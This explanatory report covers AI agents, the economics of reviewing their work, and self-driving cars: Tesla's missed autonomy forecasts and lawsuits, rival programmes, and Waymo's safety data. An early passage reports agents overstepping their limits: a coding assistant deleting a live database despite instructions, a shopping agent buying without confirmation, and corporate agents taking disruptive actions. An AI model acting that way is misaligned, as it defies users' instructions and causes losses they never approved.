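Programmers adopted agents anyway. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, written by a programmer, estimated that agents had helped with about 20% of the coding effort in August 2025 and about 60% after the improvements of the following winter. The agents still sometimes needed help and direction. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

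Rabanser and colleagues attribute this adoption to people reviewing the code before it takes effect. That works when reviewing is much quicker than doing the task. Suppose a task takes a programmer two hours, an agent gets it right 70% of the time, and a review takes 20 minutes and catches every failure. If the programmer redoes the failures by hand, the average time is 20 + 0.3 × 120 = 56 minutes, less than half the original two hours.

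A restaurant-booking agent that is right 80% of the time may save no time, although it is more accurate than the coding agent. If a booking takes five minutes by hand and checking the agent's work takes four, the average with the agent is 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 minutes. In 2024, Suleyman had advised start-ups to look for problems where being right four times out of five is acceptable, and programming turned out to be one.

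Reviewing an agent's actions doesn't protect anyone if the agent acts before the review. Rabanser and colleagues list two such cases from 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation.

Meta planned to reorganise around AI agents and cut some teams by 60%, but abandoned the effort after its agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions", according to an Ars Technica article summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

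## Tesla's yearly promises of self-driving cars

A self-driving car, like an agent that shops online, acts before anyone can review its decision, so a human supervisor has to watch it continuously. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the driver must watch the road at all times, even if the car steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself. At Level 3, the car monitors the road in limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within the area and conditions that its maker has set, and a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere. Tesla's software for private cars, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is a Level 2 system. The company claims that its driverless taxis are Level 4.

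Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has predicted almost every year since 2015 that the company's cars would soon drive without supervision. For much of that time, Tesla was charging customers thousands of dollars for "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) before the cars could drive themselves, so the company had a direct interest in people believing him.

### Eighteen predictions and their deadlines

The table lists Musk's main predictions since 2015. The gap is the number of months from each prediction to its deadline. Where Musk said "this year", the deadline is December of that year.

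| Date | Prediction | Deadline | Gap | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2015 | "full autonomy in about three years" | Oct 2018 | 36 | Not met |
| Dec 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Dec 2017 | 24 | Not met |
| Oct 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch" | Dec 2017 | 14 | Not met |
| May 2017 | Drivers can sleep at the wheel in "about two years" | May 2019 | 24 | Not met |
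| Feb 2018 | Coast-to-coast drive in "six months at the outside" | Aug 2018 | 6 | Not met |
| Nov 2018 | "full self-driving next year" | Dec 2019 | 13 | Not met |
| Feb 2019 | "feature complete" self-driving "this year" | Dec 2019 | 10 | Not met |
| Apr 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | Dec 2020 | 20 | Not met |
| Jul 2020 | "basic functionality for level five autonomy" | Dec 2020 | 5 | Not met |
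| Jan 2021 | "reliability in excess of a human this year" | Dec 2021 | 11 | Not met |
| Apr 2022 | Cameras and software as capable as a human driver | Dec 2022 | 8 | Not met |
| Jul 2023 | "better than human by the end of this year" | Dec 2023 | 5 | Not met |
| Oct 2024 | "unsupervised FSD in Texas and California next year" | Dec 2025 | 14 | Not met; taxis in Texas followed in January 2026 |
| Jan 2025 | Unsupervised paid service "in Austin in June" | Jun 2025 | 5 | Partly met, with monitors on board; met late in January 2026 |
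| Apr 2025 | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" | Dec 2026 | 20 | Not yet due |
| Jul 2025 | Driverless taxis for "half the population of the U.S." | Dec 2025 | 5 | Not met |
| Sep 2025 | "no safety driver by end of year" | Dec 2025 | 3 | Not met; some cars followed in January 2026 |
| Jan 2026 | Driverless cars in a quarter to half of the United States | Dec 2026 | 11 | Not yet due |

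None of the 16 predictions whose deadlines have passed fully came true on time. Musk did better with narrower predictions. In June 2025 he said that a car would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home that month, and one did, over about 15 miles. In January 2026 he predicted that production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, would begin in April, and it did, though very slowly.

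Musk had wanted the car to drive coast to coast and even charge without human help. In August 2025, almost eight years after the deadline, a federal judge cited Tesla's inability to "demonstrate a long-distance autonomous drive with any of its vehicles", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Tesla is also far from the promised million robotaxis. On 4 December 2026, the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,958 Tesla taxis, about 0.2% of that number.

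The two open predictions are almost certain to fail. One requires Tesla to have millions of driverless cars by the end of the month. The other requires its driverless taxis to cover a quarter of the US population, but Tesla runs taxis without a human supervisor on board only in parts of Texas and Florida, which together have about 16% of the population.

### Whether the gap shrank

The median gap in the table was 24 months for predictions made from 2015 to 2017, about 12 months for those made in 2018 and 2019, and 6.5 months for those made from 2020 to 2023. It rose to 8 months for predictions made from 2024 on.

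Between December 2015 and July 2023, a span of 91 months, Musk's deadline for roughly the same achievement slipped by 72 months, from December 2017 to December 2023. The gap between his prediction and its deadline therefore shrank by only about two and a half months a year, compared with 12 months a year if he had kept to one date. By the early 2020s the deadline was usually 31 December, so the size of the gap mostly reflected the month in which Musk was speaking, and a smaller gap did not necessarily mean that Tesla was closer to its goal.

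Tesla told California regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (Ninth Circuit, 2025). Such extrapolation can be badly wrong even if the improvement is real. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. Suppose a car makes a mistake that would cause a crash every 50 miles, and that this distance doubles every year. After three years the car goes 400 miles between such mistakes, which will impress anyone who uses it daily, but reaching 500,000 miles takes more than 13 years from the start.

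Personal experience becomes a poor guide long before that. If a system made dangerous mistakes 50 times as often as an average driver crashes, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would notice about one a year. Karpathy, who ran Tesla's self-driving work for five of these years, made a similar point with his "march of nines".

In May 2017, Musk said that the real difficulty was making a self-driving car work more than 99.9% of the time, since nobody would want to fall asleep in a car that crashes once in a thousand times. If that means once in a thousand trips, a commuter who makes two trips a day would crash about every 16 months. In the same answer, he still predicted that drivers would be able to sleep within about two years.

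Musk's later forecasts came with more caveats. In July 2023 he added, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time", and in October 2024 he admitted to being "a little optimistic with time frames". From 2024 he also began naming particular cities and states, which made his forecasts easier to check. The first driverless version of the Austin service was only seven months late.

### What Tesla delivered

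Tesla gave an early version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) to a small group of owners in October 2020 and to all North American buyers in November 2022. FSD can now drive on nearly all roads, but the owner still has to watch, and Tesla has added "Supervised" to the product's name.

The taxi service opened to invited passengers in Austin on 22 June 2025 with a small number of Model Y cars. A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat with an emergency stop button. Some cars began running without this monitor in January 2026. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, 14 months after the launch. Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, had offered driverless rides since 2020.

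The service then grew quickly. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that Tesla had counted 380,000 miles driven with no monitor in the car by late July and more than a million by 3 September. By late October the count was over 3.3 million.

| Area | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio | No human on board |
| Miami, Orlando, Tampa | No human on board |
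| San Francisco Bay Area | Safety driver in every car |
| Las Vegas | Approved but not open |
| Phoenix, Jacksonville | Announced |

The areas where the taxis run with no staff on board range from 24 square miles in Tampa to 690 in Austin. The Texas register counts the cars Tesla is allowed to run, and fewer may be carrying passengers on a given day. Still, these cars operate at Level 3 or higher, and a passenger in Dallas can fall asleep in one.

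In July 2025 Musk said that Tesla owners would "confidently" be able to add their own cars to the taxi fleet in 2026, but in October 2026 Tesla gave the date as 2027. The company also said that month that Cybercabs might reach private customers by the end of the year. Dow (2026) writes in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that those customers wouldn't be able to use them. If Tesla delivers a few Cybercabs in December, it will have met its date without giving anyone a private car that drives itself.

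### Crash reports and Tesla's safety figures

Tesla advertises that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, argues that lax methods make FSD look safer than it is.

The type of road may distort the comparison. Highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and 58% of FSD miles are on highways, according to Tesla's October 2026 report. Suppose that highways have one major crash per million miles and other roads three, whoever is driving, and that the average motorist does 30% of their driving on highways. FSD would then have 1.84 major crashes per million miles and the average motorist 2.4, which would make FSD look 23% safer even though neither is safer on any given road. Even if highways had no crashes, the same mix of roads would produce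 a difference of only 40%, so it can't explain a ninefold difference.

The human supervisor could account for much more. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 999 out of 1,000 of them. Together they crash once in a million miles, but the software alone would crash every 1,000 miles. Drivers may also switch FSD off in heavy snow or at a confusing junction, so people drive the hardest miles. Tesla's figure may be good evidence that FSD helps an attentive driver, but it is very weak evidence of how safe the car would be without one.

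Motorhead also cites federal crash data for Tesla's driver-assistance systems. From January to September 2026, crashes in which airbags deployed rose 160% on highways, to 536, and 186% on other roads, to 414. According to the newsletter, crashes increased faster than miles driven, which it links to more city driving. But other roads had about 44% of these crashes and 42% of FSD's miles, so the two types of road appear to have similar crash rates, and a small shift towards city driving would hardly change the overall rate. This comparison is rough because the crash data may include Tesla's older Autopilot software as well as FSD.

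Federal records also include fatal crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more in which the software was reportedly on. That doesn't establish that the software caused the crashes, and redactions in the public records make the cause hard for outsiders to investigate.

The taxis provide more direct evidence about driving without supervision, but it is still thin. In January 2026, when nearly all the cars still had monitors, journalists compared crash reports with Tesla's mileage and estimated one crash per 55,000 miles. That is nine times the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers, or three to four times their rate if unreported crashes are included. Tesla's advertising claims a ninefold difference in its favor, but it counts only major collisions, while the journalists' estimate includes minor ones.

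Severity also matters in judging the Cybercab's record, which includes eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened during driverless taxi service, with the cars moving at no more than about 8 km/h. The two crashes with injuries happened at higher speeds, in tests with a driver on board. Calculating a crash rate would require knowing how far the Cybercabs drove, and the number authorised in Texas grew from 45 to 449 in the first seven weeks.

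Motorhead also found five cases in the crash reports where remote operators had intervened, and questions whether the taxis operate at Level 4. They can still qualify if they stop safely and only need advice on how to continue, but not if a remote operator has to notice a hazard and rescue the car, because then a human is still watching the road.

In autumn 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, began examining two other matters. One is whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, as Tesla has certified. The other is a petition alleging that the taxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, and has not concluded that the cars were speeding. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes or injuries.

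### Shareholders: a wrong forecast is not a lie

American securities law prohibits misleading investors, so a forecast can fail without breaking it. Tesla shareholders sued in February 2023 over statements about self-driving that Musk and the company had made since 2019. On 30 September 2024, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in California, dismissed the suit. She found most of the statements protected as forward-looking, too general to sue over, or not false when made, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024).

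The safe harbor for forward-looking statements protects a company's goals and forecasts if the company gives meaningful warnings that they may fail. Tesla had already benefited from it in 2021, when an appeals court rejected a suit over its missed target of 5,000 cars a week, although factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable (Davis Polk, *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*). A company can lose this protection for three years after certain orders against fraud. The shareholders argued that an earlier settlement with the US securities regulator had this effect, but the judge disagreed (Goodwin, 2025).

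Musk made a profit of nearly $34 billion from selling Tesla shares during the period (Insurance Journal, 2024), but she also wasn't persuaded that this showed he was cashing out at other shareholders' expense.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025. It held that at least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the shareholders had not adequately alleged that Musk didn't honestly believe them. Later failures couldn't prove what he had known earlier. Tesla had also repeatedly warned investors that the technology might take longer than planned. The court refused to rehear the case in January 2026, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

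A court could therefore accept every "not met" in the table and still rule for Tesla. The judges read Musk's safety claims as meaning that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it. That helped Tesla in court, but read this way, the claims aren't evidence that the car can drive without a driver.

### Regulators and customers: claims about the present

Tesla has had more trouble with its descriptions of what its cars can already do. California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department said the cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements appeared and still couldn't, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*.

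An administrative law judge agreed that the marketing was misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the state's DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty, permanently staying the suspension of the manufacturing licence and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025, and its later release, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*).

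Tesla stopped using that name and stated more clearly that FSD needs supervision. In February 2026, California regulators decided not to suspend its sales in the state (Condon, 2026). Complying may not have hurt Tesla much. Electrek (2026) points out that the company discontinued Autopilot as a product in the United States and Canada, which pushed owners towards FSD. Around the regulator's deadline, Tesla also replaced FSD's one-off price of $8,000 with a subscription of $99 a month.

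Customers have also sued Tesla. The main case began in 2022 and concerns the company's statement that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. Tesla replies that the cars have the hardware and the software is still in development, according to Top Class Actions (2025). This defence is hard to disprove while development continues, because any missing ability could be due to unfinished software. It would fail if the software turned out to need better sensors or computers than Tesla had sold.

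In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Californians who had bought FSD between October 2016 and July 2024 to sue as a group. She thought it reasonable to assume that people spending thousands of dollars had read the hardware claim on Tesla's website. The legal commentary *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) explains that she limited the group to the period when the claim was on the site because news reports and videos alone were not enough to support that assumption.

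The Ninth Circuit overturned that decision on 16 October 2026. It held that buyers had seen different things before paying, which raised too many individual questions for a class action. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges did not rule on whether the advertising was false, and that the suit is still pending. The drivers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to let them proceed as a class, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

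## Waymo, Cruise, Ford and the wider driverless-car industry

Tesla's rivals also promised cars that would soon drive themselves, though none did so as often as Musk. Google, Nissan, Ford, Lyft and General Motors (GM) all set dates between 2017 and 2021, and missed them. Google's project later succeeded. It became Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week.

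| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | Sep 2012 | "Ordinary people" can experience self-driving cars within five years | Sep 2017 | Met late, in October 2020 |
| Nissan | Aug 2013 | Several models with commercially viable "Autonomous Drive" | Dec 2020 | Not met |
| Chris Urmson, Google | Mar 2015 | Urmson's son won't have to take a driving test | About Sep 2019 | Not met |
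| Mark Fields, Ford | Aug 2016 | Driverless taxis in high volume, with no steering wheel | Dec 2021 | Not met |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | Sep 2016 | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides | Sep 2021 | Not met |
| GM, owner of Cruise | Nov 2017 | Driverless taxis on a large scale in dense cities | Dec 2019 | Not met; a small service followed in 2022 |

### Google's forecasts in 2012 and 2015

California's governor came to Google's headquarters on 25 September 2012 to sign a law on testing self-driving cars. Google co-founder Brin said that day that people could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience the technology, according to *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself*. He had just said that he was reluctant to "overpromise", and joked that his engineers looked stressed as he answered.

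MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reports a more cautious forecast by Brin at the same event, that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade. If a paid taxi ride counts, this came true about two years early. But Brin also said that Google would work with carmakers instead of building its own cars, which suggests that he meant cars for sale. If so, the forecast failed, because in September 2022 nobody could buy a car that made whole journeys without supervision.

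Google's cars had driven about 300,000 test miles by then. The farthest they had gone without a driver having to take over for safety was about 50,000 miles, a tenth of the average distance American drivers travel between police-reported crashes. Brin said this wasn't good enough and that "there are never enough 'nines'".

In autumn 2012, some of Google's team thought they had finished, because they had built a car that could drive itself safely on highways, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not* (2015). Google lent cars to employees for their commutes and found that they did not supervise the cars properly. It therefore decided to do without a human driver, which would leave nobody in the car to correct its rare mistakes.

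In January 2015, Google expected driverless cars on public roads in two to five years, but Urmson, who ran the project, wouldn't say when there would be large numbers of them (Claims Journal, *Google Expects Driverless Cars on Public Roads in 2 to 5 Years*, 2015). Taken literally, the forecast came true early. That October, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a small Google car with a top speed of 25 mph, in what Waymo (2020) calls the first ride of its kind on public roads.

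Urmson's better-known forecast was about his 11-year-old son, who was due to take a driving test in four and a half years. In March 2015 he told the TED conference that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen", according to BBC's *TED 2015* (2015). Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) repeated the aim in July. This was more a goal than a prediction, but when reporters asked in October when people could buy a self-driving car, Urmson again indicated about four years.

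Fortune (2015) reported that most car executives expected a commercial autonomous car to take a decade or more. Their forecast proved much more accurate than Urmson's, but a year later some industry leaders were setting deadlines almost as early as Google's.

### Ford, Lyft, Nissan and Cruise

Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, announced in August 2016 that the company would have large numbers of driverless cars, with no steering wheel or pedals, in commercial taxi services in 2021. In April 2019 his successor, Jim Hackett, admitted that Ford had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive. Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted in September 2016 that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and that private car ownership would almost end in major American cities by 2025.

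Whether Nissan's forecast came true depends on what "Autonomous Drive" means. In 2019 the company began selling a car in Japan that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, as long as they kept watching the road. If that counts as autonomous driving, Nissan arguably met part of its forecast, though it had promised several models.

GM came closest of the four. It told investors in November 2017 that its subsidiary Cruise would run driverless taxis on a large scale in 2019, but postponed the launch in July 2019. Cruise began giving the public driverless rides in San Francisco in February 2022, at first only late at night.

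*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares crashes per mile in San Francisco and finds that Waymo's cars had a lower rate than the human benchmark, while Cruise's had a significantly higher one. The samples were small, with about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it would after an ordinary collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

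By the end of 2024, most of the best-known American programmes had closed or changed hands:

- Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020, less than three years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.
- Lyft agreed to sell its unit to a Toyota subsidiary in April 2021, five months before Zimmer's deadline.
- Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, shut down in October 2022.
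- Apple abandoned its car project in February 2024.
- GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

These closures show that the work cost more and took longer than the companies would accept, not that it was impossible. Waymo survived partly because its owner, Alphabet, kept funding it. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

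### What Waymo delivered, and how late

On 8 October 2020, Waymo opened its driverless service in the Phoenix area to existing members of its taxi service, and said it would admit new customers over the following weeks. The five years Brin had allowed ended on 25 September 2017, so the service opened three years and 13 days late.

Waymo began giving rides to selected members of the public in Phoenix in 2017, in cars with a safety driver. Brin had been talking about cars that would drop people off and go to park themselves, so only a lenient reading would count his forecast as met on time.

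The 2020 service was also far smaller than most people would have imagined in 2012. It covered about 50 square miles, roughly seven miles by seven, with a fleet of more than 300 minivans (Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*). It took several more years for the number of rides to grow much:

| Date | Waymo rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
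| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 |

eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the first two figures and extrapolates from them to a million weekly rides by early 2026. The real number was less than half that. Rides had doubled about every five months up to April 2025, but the next doubling took about a year and a half.

Waymo operated in 15 American cities in October 2026. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that before Waymo launches in a new city, it maps the streets and tests its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel. It may then restrict who can ride. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, it started giving rides earlier in 2026 but opened the app to everyone only on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

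The cars also get help from people. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) states that no human controls the car, "either in the vehicle or remotely", but that a remote team can help when a car has a problem. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for such problems in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every 100 rides and one every 206 miles.

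Most of these stops were probably not near-accidents. In the same quarter, Waymo's cars touched another vehicle or object, however lightly, about once every 166,000 miles. Stopping to ask for help is a driving version of abstention, and it lets a car stay safe in situations it can't handle alone. Because humans support the cars, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, concludes that the system is "highly automated" but that "it is not autonomous driving" (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

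### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes more safety data than most of its competitors. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below come from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

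| Crashes involving | Waymo | Humans over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

The comparison works as follows:

1. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, regardless of who was at fault.
2. For human drivers, it divides police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles by the miles those vehicles drove, leaving out freeways.
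3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.
4. It raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police.

The fourth step is open to challenge because the 32% is a national estimate, but leaving it out makes little difference to the result. The human rate falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower.

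The reduction varies between cities, mainly because human crash rates vary. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates in the two cities were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49.

The estimate for serious injuries is less precise because it rests on three crashes. If the human benchmark is exactly right, chance variation means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

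The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Insurance claims offer evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by Waymo staff and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to recent cars with modern driver-assistance features.

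Many Waymo cars are empty, which complicates injury comparisons with human drivers because nobody inside an empty car can be hurt, however badly it drives. Jang found that the driverless car was empty in 52% of driverless-car crashes. Among the more serious crashes, people were injured in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one, and 66% of those with human drivers. Empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in this injury rate between driverless and human-driven cars.

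This weakens Waymo's injury figures as evidence of driving skill, but it can't explain most of the improvement. Airbag crashes still fell by 82% overall. In most of the airbag crashes in Waymo's data, the only airbags that went off were in other people's cars, and the number of passengers in the Waymo doesn't affect those.

Waymo's smallest improvement over human drivers is in rear-end collisions. It had 88 that caused injuries, compared with 169 for human drivers, or 48% fewer. These make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Usually the other driver fails to stop. In Jang's data, driverless cars ran into the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them from behind. Driverless cars could still be contributing to these crashes by braking unexpectedly, though Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

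Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped (Quartz, 2026). Reimer adds that the vehicles and software keep changing, so a mile driven in 2022 is weak evidence about the car on the road today. The data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do on the city streets where they operate, but not evidence of how the cars would do on a country road in snow.

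### Why safety takes so many miles to prove

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of no deaths in m miles is:

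e^(−rm)

Suppose a fleet has driven m miles without a death. To be 95% confident that its true death rate is below the human one, m must be large enough that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing so well. Setting e^(−rm) = 0.05 gives rm = −ln 0.05, which is very close to 3, so:

m = 3 / r = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would need data from roughly 96 deaths.

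Waymo has now driven close to 275 million miles, but that distance would be enough only if none of its cars had been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Counting that death, regardless of fault, raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 435 million by about spring 2027 but would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

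*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that less severe crashes happen more often, so researchers need fewer miles to compare them. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives only 14 million miles. This is why Waymo can already show a large reduction in serious injuries but not in deaths.

The calculation also shows why companies could be so wrong about their own progress. By 2012, Google's cars had driven 300,000 miles. A car with the human death rate would have had a 99.7% chance of driving that far without killing anybody, and a car ten times as dangerous would have had a 97% chance. Brin therefore could not have learned from the road tests how close the cars were to being safe.

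### The long tail

Making the cars safer would have been slow even if everyone had known exactly how safe they were, because of the long tail (the many rare situations that together cause a large share of a system's remaining failures). Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) mentions drivers who run red lights and "close encounters of the bird kind". Urmson's examples include a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road. No engineer would think to write a rule for that, and the next strange event will be different.

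Suppose there are 10,000 types of strange situation, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. A car then meets one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Suppose also that the first time a test car meets each type, engineers permanently fix how the car handles it.

| Test miles driven | Types met at least once | Average distance between unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 3% | 1,030 miles |
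| 10 million | 63% | 2,700 miles |
| 50 million | 99.3% | 148,000 miles |

The car handles ordinary driving well from the start, but the first 300,000 miles hardly improve it. Real progress is probably slower than this, because some situations occur far less often than once in 10 million miles, and encountering a situation once often isn't enough to fix how the car handles it.

In May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways, and the company stopped its freeway rides. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) notes a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. Freeway rides gradually returned from late July. On 5 November, three of Waymo's cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

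California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November because of an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo then suspended its freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these rides in only five of its 13 operating areas.

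Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the November construction-zone incidents, so they add nothing to its crash figures, which in any case cover surface streets. A company can have an excellent crash record and still have a serious fault that hasn't yet injured anyone. Freeways also make it harder to rely on remote help, since a car that stops in a fast lane to wait for advice creates a new danger.

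Waymo succeeded partly by avoiding much of the long tail of rare driving situations. A service that covers one mapped city doesn't have to handle mountain passes or unmapped farm tracks. Each new area or type of road has brought some rare situations of its own, but forecasts in the 2010s often assumed that a car able to drive in one place would soon drive everywhere.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

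Some people had warned that this would take longer. A 2013 Technology Review article, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Self-Driving Cars Are Still a Long Way Down the Road*, called full autonomy "a distant destination". That forecast is too vague to check because it gives no date.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, took more of a risk. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every January until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The judgments below are based on what has happened since and may differ from Brooks's own scoring.

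| Event in the United States | No earlier than | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | 2021 | Cruise opened in San Francisco in 2022 | Right, unless Phoenix's suburbs count |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | Right |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere, even within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 | Wrong |
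| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in October 2026 | Still open |

The first prediction was very close. Waymo's 2020 launch in the suburbs of Phoenix came less than three months before 2021. If those suburbs count as a major city, Brooks was slightly too pessimistic.

Brooks's third prediction was badly wrong. He thought such a service was at least 14 years away, but it arrived in six and a half, when Waymo opened fully in San Francisco. GM had promised a large-scale taxi service in dense cities by the end of 2019, about four and a half years too early. Brooks, though a sceptic, was off by more than GM, since his date was at least seven and a half years too late.

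Brooks has objected that taxis supported by remote staff aren't truly driverless. By that definition, the third prediction hasn't failed, but the first two events haven't happened either, so he can't count them as successes.

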